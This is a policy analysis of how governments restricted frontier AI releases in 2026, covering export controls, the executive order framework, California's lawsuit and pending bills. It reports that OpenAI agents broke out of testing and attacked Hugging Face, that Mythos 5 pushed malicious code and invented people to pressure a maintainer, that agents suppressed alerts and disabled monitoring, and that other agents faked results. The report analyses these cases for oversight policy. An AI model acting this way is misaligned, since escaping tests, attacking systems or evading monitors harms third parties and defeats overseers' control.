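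Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days without payment and saw more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that, apart from exceptions they point out, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to fix, so their work supports the account of what the agents did but not OpenAI's assurances about the future.

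Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model reached real systems because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test connected to the internet. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes a July evaluation by AISI, a government tester, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

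Longer testing is a common reason for delaying a release. If the test environment is badly sealed, a longer delay gives a model with its safeguards off more chances to attack somebody, so officials who ask for more tests should also ask where the company will run them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its models. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity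 failures* (2026).

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's spokesperson's reply that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, but OpenAI's account supports part of the argument that the attack was foreseeable. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

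California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total only $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. The court might count differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than the penalties. The order could also cover models that OpenAI never plans to release.

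### Outsiders who reach restricted models

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, which was restricted to trusted users, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They still had access about two weeks later, though they had reportedly not used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

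David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, by carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with 50 people and about 95 per cent with 3,000. Wider trusted access helps more defenders, but whoever grants it should plan for a leak.

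Lindner said that if a chat group could get access to Mythos Preview, China had already done so. This is a guess. A foreign intelligence service is certainly more capable than a chat group, but no public evidence shows that one has used the model.

Criminals also get past account checks by using other people's accounts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, an underground service that sells supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month. One of its suppliers used a victim's stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. To the AI company, these requests seem to come from the victim. If the victim had trusted access, the thief might get it too, although Google's researchers do not report any case of this.

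These were all thefts of access, which a company can cut off once it notices. Theft of the weights would be much worse, because the thief could run the model privately for as long as they liked. A hold does little to prevent this, since the weights are on the company's servers whether or not customers can use the model. A hold may also make theft more attractive, because a rival who can't study the model through a public service would have to steal it.

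### Foreign defenders and allied governments

The order of 12 June also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission accepted that such models raise serious security concerns (Euronews, 2026) but insisted that restrictions must not discriminate against partners (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*).

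The timing was especially bad for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic only days earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that the US government would not grant the British request.

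ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered access. The order caused only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had also been arguing about what kind of access the agency would get. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) also reports that neither ENISA nor AISI got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter. AISI's exclusion could make Americans less safe as well. Its testers had got partway to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and without them a company is more likely to miss a weakness.

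European politicians who agree on little else called for Europe to have AI of its own. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among them. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, industry executives recommend treating an AI model like a cloud provider, as an outside service that could suddenly become unavailable.

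If Europe builds its own models, future American restrictions will cover a smaller share of the world's advanced AI. In the meantime, defenders who lose access to American models can use open-weight ones. Hugging Face did so in July while fighting off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder. A ban on open weights would have denied Hugging Face those models without affecting the ones attacking it.

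Restrictions on release can also keep more of the most capable AI out of public view, because they give companies another reason to keep their best models to themselves. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argued that companies already had a strong reason to do so, because a model that speeds up research is worth more if competitors cannot use it.

### Measures that reach further

Faster patching helps whether an attacker uses Kimi K3, a stolen account or a model nobody has heard of. But it can't fix flaws that are still unknown, and OpenAI's agents used several of those in July. They also used passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the internet, which no software patch would have fixed.

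Better security for model weights would make theft harder. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection, from one that deters hobbyists to one that could withstand the most capable states. In 2025 Google described its protection of Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level. AI Frontiers argues that the fifth would cost too much for any single company and would slow its research, and that governments should therefore share their expertise and help with the most demanding protections. Even perfect security would not protect weights that a company has published, or stop an outsider who logs in through a valid account.

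Goemans and colleagues suggest rules for the cloud companies whose computers run the models, which could reach some users of open weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, and most people who want to run it will have to rent machines. A cloud company could check who these customers are and look for signs of an attack. But attackers can rent from a company in another country, use a stolen cloud account, or run smaller models on their own machines.

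Oversight of internal use is the measure most likely to prevent another attack like the one in July. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its models whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company calculates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the attack.

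Monitoring can also fail. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that it had found agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Outside inspectors could check for such gaps, but American inspectors would have no right to enter Moonshot's offices.

Incident reporting would help other laboratories avoid the same mistakes. METR has documented 44 cases where agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies track every incident and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Leicht wants a public body with the power to demand evidence,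 like the one that investigates American air crashes. Such a body could have required OpenAI to hand over its records of all 80 incidents, if California's count is right. But it would start work only after somebody had noticed an incident, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to notice one.

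## Legal powers and fair procedure

Public officials need legal authority to demand a company's records or to stop it from releasing a model. Congress has passed no law on when a company may release an AI model. In June 2026 the government relied first on an executive order that asks companies to cooperate and then, ten days later, on export rules.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of companies

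Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for cyber ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as covered frontier models. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that joins can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together.

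Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define "trusted partner" or specify how long the partners' early access lasts. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

Another clause states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, so the clause protects companies less than it seems to. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue under it if officials ignore the framework's terms.

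The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer stays out or if the review is too short to find the danger. The government would also collect sensitive details about many models in one place, which would attract hackers.

### An export licence for one company

In its letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling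 chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never before sent one covering every foreign national.

Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export because people carry knowledge home. If a company shows a controlled jet-engine design to an engineer from India who is visiting its Ohio factory, the regulations treat this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, and it covers only the "release" of technology or source code.

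Using Fable 5 probably does not count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that users get answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model. But a skilled person can also recover source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs.

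*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might control. The model's weights clearly count as technology under the export regulations, but ordinary users never receive them. Some of the model's answers might also count, because the regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, including certain hacking tools. The third, all use of the model, is the hardest to bring under the regulations. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

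The government therefore had an arguable case for blocking answers that contain exploits. To justify cutting foreign nationals off from the whole model, it would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a set of countries including Russia and China, but this did not help the government's case because the letter did not specify the military-intelligence use at issue.

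### How a voluntary request became hard to refuse

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The article argues that what happened to Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Officials could now set the standard, choose the early users and decide when the public got a model, which amounts to licensing.

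Later evidence supports part of this. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index the government produced during a lawsuit over public records. The index lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that named the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials were therefore approving users regularly.

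The system gives companies less protection than a licence would, since a licence normally protects its holder as long as the holder keeps to the terms. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but the American government had it withdrawn three days later.

The administration says that its framework is voluntary and that the June letter was a last resort. Its members have disagreed about whether to go further. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dismisses most warnings about AI as hypothetical but conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

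Hassett's proposal would be slow. The US drug regulator aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and a laboratory would release about six major models in that time at the recent median of 49 days between releases. "Safe" is also harder to define for a model that does thousands of jobs. But a drug company knows the standard in advance, gets written reasons for a refusal and can ask for a hearing, and Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

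### Encryption and free speech in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code can be speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning an official barrier to speech before it occurs. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a prompt decision from a court.

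The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they could do so. The decision is therefore not binding. However, another appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

The argument that source code is speech fits AI models only partly. People write source code for other people to read, whereas a training process computes a model's weights, and nobody can read them as they would read code. A model's answers are more like speech, but a working exploit is also a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because of what the program could do. A court would probably accept a narrow order against supplying exploits. An order that also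 stopped a foreign student in the United States from using the model for unrelated purposes, such as asking about poetry, would be harder to defend.

The controls also did practical harm. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* lists encryption among several technologies where strict American controls encouraged buyers to look for other suppliers. To get export licences, American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad. Some software still supported it long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers and websites to use it. A government that makes companies weaken a product, including by requiring AI classifiers that block defensive work, should therefore plan how to remove the weakness later.

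### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013 its members added systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply this in the United States and received nearly 300 comments. Security researchers explained that the wording also covered their own work. A researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed an American licence before sending the company a working exploit as proof.

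The department dropped the draft, and American negotiators went back to the other members. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, advised the negotiators. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. An American rule took effect in March 2022.

The drafters had defined the danger by technique, but attackers and defenders use the same techniques. An AI rule that covers "finding software flaws" would repeat this mistake, while one based on who the user is and what they intend to do would be less likely to. Publishing the American rule as a draft also let people who understood the problem point it out before the rule did any damage. Only a small group can point out problems in the AI framework.

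### What a company can ask of a court

American companies usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from most of that law. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, though the second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company argued that the Commerce Department had no authority to put it on a trade blacklist over human rights, and an appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

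Anthropic might have had a better claim to be told the reasons. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the president's order to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site. The government could reply that Ralls already owned its projects, while nobody has a right to export. Still, the case shows that officials can give a company some of their reasons while protecting secrets.

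No court has settled these questions for AI. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's main sanctions law. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may never need to decide.

### The unpublished framework

In early August officials told a handful of companies that the government would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain it on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny reports that the framework itself is seven pages long and that the government cites national security among its grounds for refusing.

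The group had also asked what legal authority the framework rests on. The only record the government listed on that point was a 24 May draft of an executive order, which the president signed in final form nine days later. The draft predates both the June letter and the framework.

In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials mostly left such companies out of their briefings.

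The disadvantage may be small for now. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones, so most small developers would not face one. The disadvantage matters more for a company about to reach the threshold. OpenAI can ask officials what they expect, while a new competitor may have to guess how much time and money a review will take, and that uncertainty could deter investors.

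Secrecy can also drive customers away. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter in which five senators warned that companies might switch to Chinese open-weight models if American ones could become unavailable without explanation.

The White House says parts of the evaluation have to stay secret, which is reasonable for the test tasks and intelligence agencies' methods. Semafor's column adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking ability has strategic value. A full list of trusted partners could also help thieves choose whom to target. These concerns do not justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the legal authority for the reviews. A spokesperson told TechRadar (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*) that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material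 to everyone, but that is not a security reason for withholding it.

### Whether CAISI can do the work

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would double that amount. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, has almost six times as much funding as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, or about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

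CAISI's problems go beyond money. Transformer reports that the centre had little influence on the decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and that neither officials nor companies have to act on its findings. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI but still had no permanent head.

In June the centre was reportedly told to stop publishing evaluations. The instruction seems to apply mainly to American models, the ones the framework covers, because the centre still published its findings on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

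In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could give the testers the influence they lacked in June, but it could also make it harder for them to publish a result that the president's advisers dislike. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would reduce that danger wherever the officials work.

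### The accord and the pending bills

The September accord relies on companies to police themselves. President Trump called it morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method and that the government does not appoint the auditors.

The companies agreed on deadlines at a White House meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and a committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance.

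The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it could help prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But each company chooses its own auditor, and no law penalises a company that misses a deadline.

Two bills introduced in the House in July would give officials legal powers. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

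| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act | Department of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Emergency power | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Routine duties | Keep the ability to shut systems down, and report incidents within 15 days | Publish information about models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review |
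| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Civil or criminal |
| House committee | Homeland Security | Energy and Commerce |

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. The act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. As Broadband Breakfast describes this condition, a newly released model might not be covered, however dangerous it was.

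Both bills were still pending in late November. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January. The FRONTIER Act faces a dispute over whether it should override state laws. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-sponsor, published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws in force. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

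### Europe, Britain and China

The EU has a more developed procedure for withdrawing a model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model that may pose a systemic risk. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a provider that does not comply. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

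Britain relies on voluntary testing. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, although Transformer thinks it has more influence within its government than CAISI does.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion, and regulators can order a service suspended. The rules mainly cover content the state forbids, and they did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States could also regulate AI at home without stifling competition, but that export controls will not stop advanced AI from spreading.

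### Deciding in a hurry

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that improvised decisions tend to depend on weak evidence and chance political circumstances. Officials act on whatever comes to their attention, so a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has a reason not to disclose it. The company is more likely to disclose it if it expects a clear process with limited consequences.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins also think Mythos was an unusually easy case, because defenders could start repairing software within weeks. If a future model made it much easier to design a biological weapon, vaccines and protective equipment would take far longer to prepare. If no process exists by then, the decision may fall to intelligence agencies, which favour secrecy and central control. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews by CAISI, since they do not expect Congress to act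 soon enough.

The one advantage of improvising is speed. Officials acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, faster than most formal procedures allow. But they could have acted just as quickly with a wider choice of measures. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the government's use of such blunt tools on the lack of a standard process and proportionate remedies.

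Legislation can still rest on poor reasoning. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The pending bills show how this could happen. If AI is treated mainly as a cybersecurity problem, it seems natural to give Homeland Security the power to shut models down, and nobody has to explain why that department should also judge the harm to hospitals or researchers who lose a model. Calling a risk a cybersecurity risk also does not establish how much harm a release would add. Anyone proposing a restriction should be able to justify it without using the word "cybersecurity".

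### A checklist for a defensible order

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei made a similar request days before the June letter: he asked for the government to be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of outside assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The table adds a narrow scope and an expiry date, and shows what officials could reasonably keep secret.

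| Requirement | What officials should provide | What they may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Stated evidence | What the model can do that available models cannot, and who tested it | Working exploits, jailbreak prompts and intelligence sources |
| Published standard | The definition of a covered model, the pass mark and the deadline for a decision | The test tasks |
| Narrow scope | Which abilities and users the order covers, and why a milder measure would fail | The names of suspects |
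| Expiry | The date when the order lapses unless officials renew it | Nothing |
| Appeal | Written reasons, time to reply and access to a judge | Classified evidence, which the judge can read in private |
| Outside review | An assessment by testers who work for neither the company nor the office that issued the order, with a report to Congress | A classified annex |

Officials need not complete all of this before acting in an emergency. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. An AI law could similarly let officials restrict a model the same day, but require them to give the company their reasons within two days and persuade a judge if they wanted the restriction to last more than two weeks. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under such a law the government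 would have had to defend it in court once. By then, Anthropic could have shown the judge its comparison with other models.
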